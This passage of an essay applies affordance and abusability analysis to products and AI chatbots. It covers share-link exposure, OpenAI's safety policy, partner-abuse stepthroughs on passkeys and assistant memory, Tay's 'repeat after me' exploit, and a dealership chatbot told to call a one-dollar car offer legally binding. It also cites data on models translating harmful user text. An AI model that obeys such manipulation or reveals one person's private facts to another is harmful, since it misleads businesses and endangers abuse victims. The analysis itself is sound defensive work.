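The evidence about what users understood is indirect and comes mainly from the chats themselves, since few people would knowingly publish such things. Willison argues that the confusion was reasonable. "Discoverable" is jargon, and to understand the line below it a user has to know that a link can be public yet practically impossible to guess, that search engines keep indexes, and that a website can influence what goes into them. Many people click through any question that stands between them and their goal. Willison also suspects that the option made so little sense that some users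 assumed the description couldn't be literally true, since hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a friend also wants it on Google. Some users may also have been reassured by OpenAI's website, which, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, had at one point said shared links were not designed to appear in public search results.

OpenAI had removed the box by 3 August. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) links the removal to a growing number of privacy complaints. OpenAI also began working with search engines to remove the pages, which took longer than removing the box.

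Meta's AI app had a similar problem despite much clearer wording. Its sharing menu had options to create a link for specific people or to "Post to feed", with a note that anyone could see a conversation posted to the public feed, known as Discover. Willison saw and praised this wording in August, but Meta may have improved it since June, when, according to a Futurism headline, people didn't realise the app was publishing their humiliating secrets. The "Post to feed" button was still there, and the app showed people the public feed when they first opened it.

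In the model's terms, ChatGPT's box *allowed* publication for users who understood it. For someone who ticks every box to get a link, it came closer to a *request*. Meta's app *encouraged* publication, because the feed on its opening screen made posting look normal. This difference suggests that the two companies needed different fixes. Better wording might have helped ChatGPT's users perceive what the box did, but Meta's wording was already clear, at least by August, and the encouragement came from the feed.

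The answer changes again for other people. A stranger who came across a ChatGPT conversation could read it but might not know who wrote it, while a colleague or former partner who recognised the details would know. Someone the user had discussed in the chat, perhaps a spouse or a patient, had no say because they never saw the box and had no link to delete.

This was mainly exposure, since people published their own conversations by mistake and the harm didn't require malice. It would become abuse if someone searched for the chats to embarrass or blackmail the people who wrote them. The exposed chat would then be the first step of an abuse vector. McDermott and Fox define an abuse case as involving a malicious actor, so a team using only that method could easily miss the user's initial mistake. Affordance analysis doesn't require a malicious actor, which makes it useful for harms that begin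 with a confused user.

A public link can also expose users' content without a badly worded box. In July 2026, users warned that Google was showing conversations and files that people had made with Anthropic's Claude. *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that Axios could still find publicly shared files, though not conversations. Claude conversations and files are private unless the user creates a public link. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines a list of these links, and that nobody can guess or discover them unless people choose to share them. Someone who sends a link to a single friend may still have less protection than they expect, because the friend can post it somewhere that Google will find it. Google indexes whatever is on the open web, as Fast Company explained, but site owners can have pages removed from its results.

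### A safety policy read the same way

The fullest application of the affordance model to AI examines a policy document rather than a product. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the policy defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

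The researchers first compared the risks the policy singles out for evaluation with a list of 24 AI risk categories compiled at MIT. They then examined what individual passages of the policy requested, demanded, encouraged, discouraged, refused or allowed for three parties: OpenAI's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group, and its board's safety committee.

The researchers concluded that the policy requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands evaluation of none. It prioritises biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, which leaves 21 of the 24 risk categories without priority. It also allows the chief executive or a designee to reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without it, and refuses the group the power to block these decisions. The board may reverse decisions, but the researchers class this as a request to intervene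 when necessary, not a demand. They found that the policy encourages OpenAI to release systems with a "medium" capability for severe harm.

The findings about who can overrule whom are the most convincing, because anyone can check them against the quoted passages. They also show why it helps to analyse one party at a time, since the same sentence gives the leadership freedom and takes power from its advisers. The finding about "medium" capabilities is weaker. It rests largely on OpenAI's decision to drop the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its work, and "allows" would describe that at least as well as "encourages".

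The researchers support the claim that the policy demands nothing partly by pointing out that it is only a PDF file, but on that reasoning no written policy could demand anything. Yet they find that the same PDF *refuses* the advisory group a veto, and they rank refusals and demands as equally strong. Davis co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent trial of the model. It does show that the method can turn a vague impression that a policy is "weak" into specific claims that others can dispute.

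### What an AI system can reach

AI safety researchers use "affordance" in another sense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research define affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. They write about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. In their definition, the AI system takes the place of Gibson's animal, and the tools and networks around it are its environment.

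Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from *permissions*, which are a system's authorisations to use them. Connecting an assistant to an email account gives it an affordance, and its permissions determine whether it may send a message without asking its user. Stix and colleagues advise developers to ask whether a task needs an affordance, to consider every action the affordance could enable, and to keep permissions to the minimum.

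A single design decision can create affordances for both an AI assistant and the people who can influence it. If a company connects its assistant to a door lock, the assistant gains a way to affect the house, and so does anyone who can speak to it or get it to read a message. Reviewers who consider only the assistant's affordances might conclude that it can be trusted with the lock and overlook who else can now open the door.

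### Too vague, and never tested?

Critics have long complained that "affordance" can mean almost anything. Koutamanis (2026), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, writes that design research on the subject "equally inspires and frustrates". Davis and Chouinard acknowledge that some scholars would drop the term, but argue that it becomes useful once analysts separate affordances from features and outcomes and state how strong each affordance is.

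The boundaries between the six mechanisms are unclear, as Davis and Chouinard accept. A commenter on Davis's 2015 post asked whether there was any objective standard for assigning a design to a category. The three conditions partly answer this. Two analysts who disagree about whether ChatGPT's box was a request may have different users in mind, and can settle the matter by saying which users they mean. If they still disagree about the same user, the model has no rule for deciding who is right. A team can at least have two people classify a design separately and investigate any differences.

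Norman raised a more serious objection in 1999. Designers were debating what their screens afforded, with "no data, just opinion", and he thought argument couldn't establish what people believe about an interface. He recommended watching people use it in their normal surroundings, and cited his partner Jakob Nielsen's advice that three to five people are enough for most purposes.

The objection is right that calling a box a "request" doesn't show that anyone misread it. But a team can use the analysis to decide what to test. In ChatGPT's case, the team could find people who have just ticked the box and ask them, "Who can read your chat now?" If several named only the friend they were sending it to, the team would have evidence before release that users misread the box.

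Five people are too few to find rare mistakes, though. If one user in a thousand misreads an option, a test with five people has about a 1 in 200 chance of including such a person. If a million people share a chat, the same rate would expose a thousand of them. The team behind a very large product may therefore have to act on an analysis that a small test failed to confirm, particularly if few people want the option. Willison similarly argues for removing the ChatGPT box because it offered little to the tiny group who wanted it and could do real harm to everyone else.

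### The empty box

A sharing menu displays its options, but a chatbot's main part is an empty text box. The box shows that people can type but not what they could ask for, so almost everything it allows is a hidden affordance in Gaver's sense.

A chat interface weakens one of the barriers to misuse in ordinary software. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that most chatbots hardly constrain how people interact with them, and that conversation removes the need for technical skill. Someone who once needed an image editor and some practice to fake a picture can now ask for one in a sentence, as users did with other people's photos on X. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, dexterity is almost no longer a condition. Perception still is, since users have to know that a function exists, but that barrier can disappear quickly. A function buried in a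 menu stays obscure until people find the menu, while a request that works in a chat box can spread in a single screenshot.

A chatbot's replies can also reveal possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues note that chatbots often end an answer by offering the user several ways to continue. These are sequential affordances, like a handle that a person discovers will turn after grasping it, except that the chatbot describes the next step in words. A user who began with an innocent request may receive a suggestion that no designer reviewed.

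A chatbot's refusals are also less firm than they look. A greyed-out button blocks everyone in the same way, but a chatbot that declines a request may accept it in different words or on another day, so a refusal often discourages a patient user without stopping them. An analyst can't tell from the screen whether a user could get around a refusal, and has to type requests as people with different motives and amounts of patience would.

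## Abusability analysis and the ordinary abuser

Many software companies employ security engineers, hire outside teams to break into their products and reward strangers who report flaws. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in a 2019 conference talk, *Abusability Testing*, that companies should put similar effort into finding harm that requires no break-in. Soltani uses *abusability* to mean the possibility of people using a product to harm others or society at large.

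In a Wired interview reproduced by MacSurfer, Soltani urged companies to classify known abuses as they classify security flaws, to predict new ones, and to consult outsiders such as academics and even science-fiction authors. Large companies already had teams that dealt with abuse, but these often waited for users to report it. Soltani also pointed to fixes that preserved a product's benefits. For example, after people used WhatsApp to spread false news and calls for violence, the company limited mass forwarding without weakening the app's encryption.

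Soltani was mostly concerned with large-scale harm, such as election disinformation. Researchers who study domestic abuse have since turned abusability testing into a step-by-step method for cases where the abuser and the target know each other and may share a home.

### An abuser who can log in

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer et al., 2018) examines how abusive partners use technology. It draws on focus groups in New York City with 39 survivors and interviews with 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Participants described 27 types of attack, and most required only basic skills, such as guessing a password or setting up a fake profile. Even the most advanced attacks relied on ready-made tools that anyone could find online.

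Many of these abusers are what Freed and colleagues call *UI-bound adversaries* ("UI" stands for user interface). They can already get into the victim's device or account, and they do only what the ordinary interface allows. Some force the victim to reveal a password, while others never need one. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan that showed them whom the victim had called.

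Standard defences do little against the ordinary abuser. A login screen keeps strangers out, but the abuser has the right password. Malware scanners have nothing to find. Moderators may see nothing wrong with a message that frightens the victim.

Freed and colleagues therefore proposed safety reviews in which an engineer examines each new feature from the abuser's point of view. The aim is to make the product harder for abusers to use while keeping it easy for everyone else. Their example is an app that displays the user's recent locations on its opening screen. The display is of little use to most users but very useful to an abuser who picks up the phone, so the company could remove it without losing much.

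Unlike in that example, the abuser and the legitimate user sometimes want the same thing from the screen, which makes the choice harder.

### When the product is used as intended

Stephenson and colleagues sort the abuse of smart devices with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the device is hidden from the victim. If it is, as with a tracker inside a teddy bear, they call the abuse *covert spying*. If the victim knows where the device is, the second question is whether the abuser owns or shares it. If not, the abuse is *unauthorised access*. If so, the third question is whether the abuse relies on the device's primary function. They call it *intended use* if it does, as when someone watches the victim with a security camera, and *repurposing* if it doesn't, as when someone listens to a room through a smart speaker's calling feature.

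Different kinds of abuse need different remedies. Victims of covert spying need tools that find hidden devices, and victims of unauthorised access need an easy way to revoke old permissions. Neither remedy helps against intended use, where the abuser is authorised to operate the device. Stephenson and colleagues found that this often happens when one person has sole control of a shared device or brings it home without the other's consent, but it can also happen with devices that both people agreed to buy.

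Hutchings (*Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, 2026) argues that security engineers overlook such cases because they assume the attacker is someone other than the user. In an abusive home, the attacker may be the account's administrator. Hutchings adds that software can't distinguish care from control, since a parent checking that a child has reached school and a partner spying on someone's movements use location tracking in the same way. Hutchings concludes that nobody can patch the abuse without breaking the feature.

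The point about detection is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. A tracking app that regularly tells the people it tracks who can see their location would still let a parent check on a child, and it would make secret tracking harder. Hutchings similarly recommends that companies make secret monitoring difficult and design for "the household" instead of "the user". Notices have limits, though. An abuser who controls the victim's phone can dismiss them, and one who discovers that the victim is seeking help may become violent.

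### Where abusers get their ideas

*Spy-oT* (Turk and Hutchings, 2025) investigated how people learn to abuse smart-home devices. The researchers ran two two-hour events, one with 16 participants and one with 9. Participants explored the devices and looked for ways to abuse them while thinking aloud. The researchers then counted the ways participants had discovered abuses.

| Method of discovery | As the initial approach | At any stage |
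|---|---|---|
| Using the interface | 23 | 40 |
| Handling the device | 19 | 31 |
| Testing an idea they already had | 3 | 12 |

Each column adds up to more than 25, the number of participants, so the numbers aren't counts of people, but they do show that participants seldom started with a plan. Instead, participants opened menus, pressed buttons and noticed what they could do. Whatever their technical skill, they concentrated on non-technical abuses. Some suggested more elaborate attacks, but most weren't feasible. One, for example, involved loading malicious software through a charging port that couldn't carry data.

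From this, Turk and Hutchings developed the *functionality-enabled adversary*, an abuser who gets ideas from a product's features and uses those features to carry them out. The UI-bound adversary describes the limits of what an abuser can do, while the functionality-enabled adversary also describes where the idea for the abuse comes from. If Turk and Hutchings are right, someone can get the idea for abuse from a harmless-looking menu, which a company that thinks only about limits might overlook.

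In a small exploratory study like this, one participant is enough to show that an abuse is possible and that ordinary people can find it in an afternoon, but the study can't show how often abusers use the same method at home. The set-up probably also made participants more likely to discover abuses by handling the devices, since the researchers gave them unfamiliar ones and asked them to explore. Someone who wants to control a particular person already has a goal and may look for a feature that serves it. Because the participants had no real target, the study also provides little evidence about which abuses do the most harm.

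Even so, the results give product teams good reason to explore a product before they list its possible abuses.

Turk and Hutchings concluded that access control and logging both need redesigning. Logs are awkward because a victim can use one to find out who turned off the heating, but an abuser can use the same log to see when the victim came home.

### Prompts for a review

Exploration can miss whole types of harm, so a team also needs a checklist. The *Human HARMS model*, which Turk and colleagues tried on a smart speaker, has five categories, each with questions for reviewers.

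| Category | What reviewers ask | Example with a smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Could someone send hurtful messages or cause a disturbance? | Setting alarms for the middle of the night |
| Access and infiltration | Could someone gain, extend or share access? | Making purchases by voice through the owner's account |
| Restrictions | Could one user limit or remove another's access? | Giving another adult a child's account |
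| Manipulation and tampering | Could someone alter information to confuse another person, or collect it to control them? | Deleting calendar events so that someone misses appointments |
| Surveillance | Could someone watch other people or see their past activity? | Reading the history of what others have asked |

HARMS's inventors compared its results with those from STRIDE, a widely used Microsoft checklist covering spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. They found the risk of someone editing the owner's calendar with both checklists. STRIDE was better for finding ways to interfere with the hardware, and HARMS was better for finding harassment, which has no equivalent category in STRIDE. Because the inventors carried out both analyses themselves, the comparison illustrates how the checklists differ but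 doesn't measure which works better. They recommend using the two together.

HARMS also gives less help with solutions than STRIDE does. Each STRIDE category corresponds to a property engineers know how to protect, such as the availability of a service. Turk and colleagues acknowledge that several of their categories don't suggest a general defence. For example, a team that discovers its alarm can be used to wake a housemate every night still has to decide what to do about it.

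### How common misuse is

Moh and colleagues used two surveys to estimate how often people experience this kind of behaviour. They first asked 100 people to describe incidents with smart-home devices in their own words, and sorted the incidents into ten types. They then asked 483 people, chosen to match the US population demographically, whether anything similar had happened to them in the previous five years.

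In the larger survey, 43% said someone had used one of their devices without explicit permission. At least 19% had experienced misuse, which Moh and colleagues define as unauthorised use that breaks norms or expectations and leaves the owner uncomfortable or disapproving. Incidents ranged from accidentally seeing what someone had watched on television to deliberate long-term spying, so the 19% is not an estimate of domestic abuse. Whether people minded depended on details such as the other person's intentions and their relationship. A design team therefore can't assume an action will be harmless in every home.

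The surveys also leave out much of the problem Hutchings describes. They count use without the *owner's* permission, so a man who watches his wife through a camera he owns would not appear in either figure. A company that relied on these figures alone would conclude that it mainly had to protect owners from other people.

### Six stages of abusability analysis

*A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete method and demonstrates it on *passkeys*, digital credentials used instead of passwords. A passkey is stored on a device or synchronised through a cloud account, and its owner typically approves each login with a fingerprint or PIN. Passkeys protect people from fake websites that steal passwords, but may not protect them from a partner who knows the PIN.

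The analysis has six stages:

1. **Identify threat models.** The team describes, in a sentence or two, who the abuser is, what they want and what they can do. For passkeys, the abuser wanted to get into the victim's account, lock the victim out or *gaslight* them, which means manipulating them into doubting their own judgement. The abuser could unlock the victim's device or log in to the account from another one.
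2. **Assess functionality.** Analysts use the product as ordinary customers would and record everything it lets them do. The researchers did this with six online services and found that two of them gave users no way to revoke a passkey.
3. **Hypothesise abuse vectors.** The team compares the list of functions with the threat models and works out how an abuser might use them. Six meetings produced seven possible abuse vectors.
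4. **Design stepthrough protocols.** A *stepthrough* is a scripted walk through the interface in which testers play the abuser and the victim. The script marks who performs each step and includes the victim's attempts to notice the abuse and recover from it.
5. **Test the abuse vectors.** Analysts follow the scripts and record exactly what happens. The researchers carried out 87 stepthroughs on test accounts.
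6. **Summarise with scenarios.** The team turns each successful test into a short story that managers, engineers and lawyers can understand. In one of the published stories, a jealous teenager learns a classmate's password and locks her out of her account on the gaming site Roblox.

The third stage produces something close to a misuse case, which the team then tries on the real product. Without that test, a team may overlook a safeguard that stops the abuse or trust one that doesn't work.

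The second stage matters because of functionality-enabled adversaries. Analysts explore the product without a script, as an abuser browsing the menus would. The researchers found several faults at this stage, before they had any abuse vectors to test.

### Whether the victim can notice and recover

Five of the seven hypothesised vectors were adding the abuser's fingerprint to the victim's device, copying the victim's passkey, registering a new passkey for the abuser, deleting the victim's passkey, and revoking it. The other two falsified the information that the victim would check for signs of an intruder. Each of the seven worked on at least one service. The study covered 19 services, and the researchers could run stepthroughs on 12 of them.

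Copied passkeys worked on all 12 services, so a count of successful attacks would have hidden the differences that the separate checks for noticing and recovering revealed. On GitHub, Google and Microsoft, the settings showed when each passkey was last used, so an attentive victim might spot an unfamiliar login. On Amazon, eBay, TikTok and Twitter, nothing visible changed. Most services let the victim revoke the passkey, but Daffalla and colleagues found no way to do so on TikTok, so the abuser kept access.

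Deleting the victim's passkey also worked on every service, but it was less serious because the victim would discover the deletion at the next login and could still get in with a password. The fingerprint attack was much harder to notice. None of the operating systems notified the victim, and those that listed fingerprints gave them labels such as "Finger 1" and "Finger 2". A victim who suspected something would have to remove all the fingerprints and register their own again.

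Changing a password, which many people would try first, usually didn't help. Only eBay revoked existing passkeys when the user changed the password. On Adobe, GitHub, LinkedIn and Samsung, an abuser who was already logged in could keep using the account for more than an hour after the victim revoked the passkey.

Analysts who run these checks have just played the abuser and know what to look for, so a page that gives them enough evidence may mean nothing to a victim. *Maybe there’s only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 people. In one-hour sessions, participants investigated test accounts on Google, PayPal or LinkedIn to which the researchers had added an abuser's passkey. To secure an account fully, they had to remove that passkey, change the password and make sure the abuser was logged out.

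None of the participants managed all three without help, and many didn't find the abuser's passkey until a researcher gave them a hint. After completing Google's security check-up, many believed the account was safe, although the tool didn't cover passkeys. The researchers call this a "false finish". Others removed every passkey, including the victim's. PayPal and LinkedIn told users to delete a removed passkey from the device that stored it. The victim couldn't do this because the device was the abuser's phone, so some participants thought they had failed when they had already succeeded.

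Lack of education doesn't explain these results. Every participant had a degree, 14 considered themselves highly skilled with technology, and seven worked as consultants at a clinic that helps survivors of abuse secure their accounts. The situation was artificial, since participants were helping an imaginary friend or client. A real victim would know their own devices better, but might also be frightened or have the abuser in the next room. The results are a good reason for product teams to repeat the victim's part of a stepthrough with people who haven't seen the abuser's part.

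### A memory shared by a household

The same six stages apply to an AI assistant. Suppose a company sells a kitchen assistant, a speaker with a screen, that keeps one memory for the whole household. It stores allergies, shoe sizes and appointments so nobody has to repeat them. Anyone at home can ask what it remembers, correct a fact by speaking, or open the full list in an app.

The team starts with two threat models. In one, an abuser wants to know what their partner is planning. In the other, an abuser wants their partner to doubt their own memory. Both abusers live in the home and have an ordinary account but no technical skill.

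Two testers then use the assistant for a week as a couple would. They notice three things that wouldn't look alarming to a family that gets along. The assistant saves appointments people mention in passing, even if nobody has asked it to. The list in the app doesn't show who supplied a fact, and a correction replaces the old version without leaving a trace.

The threat models and the testers' notes suggest two abuse vectors. In the first, Ruth, who is thinking of leaving her husband Alan, tells the assistant about an appointment with a divorce lawyer while planning her week. Alan later asks the assistant what is coming up and learns about the lawyer. In the second, Alan tells the assistant that Ruth's ten o'clock job interview is at noon. Ruth asks the assistant when the interview is and misses it, and Alan tells her she must have got the time wrong.

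Both vectors would count as repurposing under Stephenson and colleagues' questions, because the assistant would still be usable without memory. That classification is odd, since the company advertises the assistant's ability to recall facts for people in the house. For software with many functions, it makes more sense to ask about the purpose of the particular feature. By that standard, at least the reading of stored facts is intended use.

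The team can test both vectors with one short stepthrough. Beforehand, the tester playing Ruth tells the assistant about the lawyer and the ten o'clock interview.

| What the team checks | What the testers do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Alan read Ruth's facts? | Alan asks about the week's plans and opens the list | The lawyer's appointment doesn't appear | It appears, or the assistant reveals that it is withholding something |
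| Can Ruth notice? | Ruth checks who has seen the appointment | Ruth can see that Alan viewed it | Ruth finds no sign of this |
| Can Ruth stop further reading? | Ruth deletes the appointment and Alan asks again | It no longer appears anywhere | It survives in a summary or an old conversation |
| Can Alan plant a false fact? | Alan changes the interview to noon and Ruth asks for the time | The assistant says ten, or says that Alan changed it to noon | The assistant says noon and doesn't mention Alan |
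| Can Ruth notice? | Ruth opens the entry for the interview | It shows both times and who made the change | It shows only the new time |
| Can Ruth recover? | Ruth restores the correct time and locks it, and Alan tries again | The correct time remains | Alan can change it again |

The assistant described above would probably fail most of these checks. Its refusals need testing as carefully as its answers, because if it told Alan that it couldn't discuss Ruth's appointments, he would learn that she had some.

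The obvious fix is to give each person a private memory and share only the facts they choose, such as allergies. The company could also record who supplied each shared fact and keep earlier versions. These changes would make the product less convenient, because Alan could no longer ask when Ruth will be home unless she had shared it. The changes would also need testing. If Alan knows Ruth's PIN, he can open her private memory, which may hold more secrets than the shared one because she believes it is safe. A record of who viewed each fact would help Ruth, but Alan could also use it to find out that she had been checking on him.

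For the final stage, the team might write: "Alan changes the time of Ruth's interview. The assistant gives her the wrong time, and she believes the mistake was hers." A manager can understand this without reading the test results.

### Attackers with technical skill

Abusability analysis focuses on people who use the ordinary interface, change settings or install readily available apps. Daffalla and colleagues warn that it may be less effective against attackers who can exploit flaws in the software. The kitchen assistant could pass every check in the table and still have a bug that exposes its memory to the internet. The threat models in the example also leave out outsiders who plant false facts in an assistant's memory through something it reads. A company therefore also needs ordinary security testing.

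An abusability analysis may also need other threat models for domestic abuse. Daffalla and colleagues chose theirs based on long experience researching such abuse. They advise teams without that experience to review the published research, because a team that leaves out a type of abuser at the first stage is unlikely to test for that type later.

### Tests that give different results

A scripted test works best when a feature behaves the same way each time. A settings page that fails to show a new fingerprint today will normally fail to show it tomorrow. Daffalla and colleagues recommend repeating a test when a system behaves inconsistently, for example because of bugs, but inconsistency is normal for a language model.

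Suppose the company keeps the shared memory but instructs the model not to tell one person about another's appointments, and the model has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking this rule on each attempt, independent of the others. Ten tests would all pass about 82% of the time, and the team would need 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If Alan asked once a day for two months, he would have about a 70% chance of getting an answer.

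The team should vary the wording of each request as well as repeat it, because the failure rate may depend on the wording. A model that reliably refuses a direct question about Ruth's appointments might mention the lawyer when Alan asks which evening would suit a dinner party. The team should report how often each version fails, instead of a single pass or fail for the feature. It should also rerun the tests whenever the company changes the model, since the old results may no longer apply.

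A better solution is to take the decision away from the model. If the software retrieves only the facts that Alan is allowed to see, the model has no stored record of the lawyer to reveal, however he phrases the question. The retrieval step is ordinary code, so the team can test it with a script and expect the result to hold. The remaining difficulty is recognising who is speaking. In a busy kitchen, the assistant may mistake Alan's voice for Ruth's, so the company might decide that the assistant should never read private facts aloud.

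## Features that repeat or alter what users supply

The kitchen assistant could harm Ruth only by revealing or changing facts that the household had stored. In other cases the abuser supplies the harmful material, such as a slogan, a threatening letter or a photo of someone else. The product repeats, translates or edits it, as it would for any user, and the result appears under the product's name or reaches its audience.

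A product that repeats or alters what users supply can make the material much more harmful. A slur that would attract little notice from an anonymous account makes the news when it comes from a large company's chatbot. Editing a photo at home produces only the altered photo, but a chatbot that replies in public can also put it directly below the victim's own post.

### Tay and "repeat after me"

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages from its public Twitter account. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline within about a day.

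Many of Tay's worst posts were users' own words. If a user told Tay to repeat something, it posted the text from its own account. Someone discovered this on the first afternoon and shared it on the message board 4chan, whose users were already trying to provoke the bot. Screenshots of Tay's posts then spread, sometimes without the requests that had produced them.

Tay also produced offensive posts that nobody had dictated. When a user asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais's atheism, for example, it replied with a sentence connecting atheism to Hitler. It isn't clear how many of the offensive posts were of each kind, but the difference affects the remedy. Microsoft could have stopped the echoes by removing one function, whereas the other posts came from the way Tay composed sentences. Copying what people typed explains the echoed posts more simply than the popular explanation at the time,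 which was that trolls had taught Tay to be racist. There is little evidence that Tay reused the echoed phrases in later conversations.

Microsoft said in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built a lot of filtering into Tay, studied it extensively with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested it under various conditions. The company said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and it took full responsibility for the oversight. It added that nobody could predict every misuse without learning from mistakes.

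Microsoft said its stress tests were meant to make interacting with Tay a positive experience, which may help to explain the oversight. Someone who gets a chatbot to repeat a slur is probably enjoying the interaction. The post harms the people who read it or whom it insults, and they may never have spoken to Tay. Zoë Quinn, the game developer, wrote afterwards that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

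Ingram reported that Microsoft apparently hadn't filtered specific terms, such as racist labels. Microsoft's claim about filtering may still be true. Tay had prepared replies for some controversial topics, so the company may have filtered by topic without checking the words that users asked Tay to repeat.

Microsoft never explained whether someone had built the repeating function or Tay had learned it. Ingram thought Tay was designed to repeat users' statements to engage them, as earlier chatbots had done. The behaviour fits that account, since a rule for copying text exactly after a fixed command is easy to write, and older chatbot scripts contained such rules. However, Microsoft described Tay as a machine learning project, and a system trained on conversations might also learn to imitate.

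A complete list of Tay's functions would have included the rule if a developer wrote it, but if Tay learned it, the team could have found it only by talking to the bot, as with abilities that nobody specified in current language models.

### Commercial echoes

Companies had seen this problem before Tay. In 2015, Coca-Cola launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, as Ingram recounts. The prank drew attention because the passages appeared under Coca-Cola's name, and few people would have noticed them on an unknown account.

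A customer's words can also look like a company's commitment when the company's chatbot repeats them. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a customer service chatbot on its website that used OpenAI's technology. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told it to agree with whatever he said and to describe its answers as legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the chatbot accepted. Bakke posted the exchange online, other people began playing with the chatbot, and the dealership took it down.

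Bakke didn't get the car, and nobody appears to have taken the matter to court. A claim would probably have failed, because courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have taken an offer seriously, and Bakke had set the price and dictated the language that made it sound binding. The episode embarrassed the dealership but established no rule about when a chatbot's promises bind the company that runs it.

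The chatbot restated Bakke's terms as if they were the dealership's, whereas Tay had copied a sentence word for word. A filter for offensive language would not have caught this, because "yes" is a fine answer to a reasonable offer. The dealership could instead have had ordinary software, rather than the model, supply prices from the stock list, and allowed only salespeople to agree to a sale. Customers could then no longer have haggled with the chatbot, but it had never been able to give them a real discount.

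### Harmful text in a harmless task

It is easy to notice when a model repeats a user's words in public, but the same thing happens in private whenever someone asks a model to translate, summarise or improve a document. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a harmless task involves a harmful document.

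The researchers used a model without safeguards to write texts in ten categories that OpenAI's policies prohibit, including violence, hatred and self-harm. They kept 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated content checker, classified as harmful. They paired each text with nine ordinary tasks and gave all 12,213 combinations to each of nine models. They used the same API to check the responses for harmful content.

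| Task | Where most of the content comes from | Harmful responses, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The user's text | 51% |
| Summarising | The user's text | 40% |
| Explanation | The text and the model's own knowledge | 35% |
| Story writing | The text and the model's own knowledge | 33% |
| Polishing | The user's text | 32% |
| Extending the text | The text and the model's own knowledge | 27% |
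| Dissemination | The model's own knowledge | 15% |
| Writing in a given style | The model's own knowledge | 10% |
| Writing on the same topic | The model's own knowledge | 7% |

The averages hide large differences between models and between subjects. Across all tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses 45% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, GPT-5.2 36% and Llama 3 only 4%. Qwen3 produced a harmful translation for 96% of the texts. Newer models didn't always have lower rates, as GPT-4 Turbo's was 22%, well below GPT-5.2's. On average, a text containing graphic violence led to harmful responses in nearly five of the nine tasks, compared with fewer than one for a hateful text.

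Checking the task doesn't catch such texts because the instruction is the same whatever the document contains. "Translate this into French" could accompany a recipe or a guide to bullying someone. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests and not to supply dangerous information, but here the request is acceptable and the user supplies the dangerous part. Chu and colleagues looked through 500 examples from a large public safety-training dataset and found none that resembled a translation task.

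One of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked models to write posts about a fictional character, using either the user's text alone or that text together with the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 32 percentage points higher when it used only the user's text, which suggests that it applied less scrutiny to material it was given than to material it had to produce itself.

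Models can often recognise harmful content when told to check for it. The researchers asked six models to check hateful texts for safety before translating them. The rate of harmful translations fell below 5% for five models, and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, models handled hatred better than any other category in the main experiment, so the same instruction may help less with graphic violence.

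A company can also put a separate filter in front of the model. The filters that Chu and colleagues tried blocked almost every harmful text submitted by itself, but several failed when the text was part of a longer, mostly harmless document. With Llama Guard 2, GPT-5.2's rate rose from zero for texts submitted alone to 96% for whole documents, then fell to 17% when the filter examined the document in pieces of up to 300 words. With the Moderation API, the rate was about 5% for whole documents and 1% for pieces, but the researchers had used that API to choose the texts, which gave it an advantage over the other filters.

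The rates also need careful interpretation because every faithful translation of a harmful text counts as a failure, regardless of who wants it or why. A woman who receives a threat in a language she can't read needs an accurate translation, and so does the police officer she shows it to. Chu and colleagues point to a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. But a human translator usually knows something about the client, while a model may have only the text. Some of the high rates may therefore reflect a developer's decision to let people work with documents they already have.

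The tasks also differ in how much they help someone who means harm. Translating a threat lets it reach someone who couldn't read the original, and polishing it may make it more frightening. Summarizing it would usually help a moderator more than the person who wrote it. A single rule for all user-supplied text would not account for these differences.

### Grok and other people's photos

With images, even checking both the task and the content may not be enough. A holiday photo is harmless, and so is a request to change someone's clothes. The edited picture might look like any other beach photo, but it is harmful because the person in it never agreed to appear that way.

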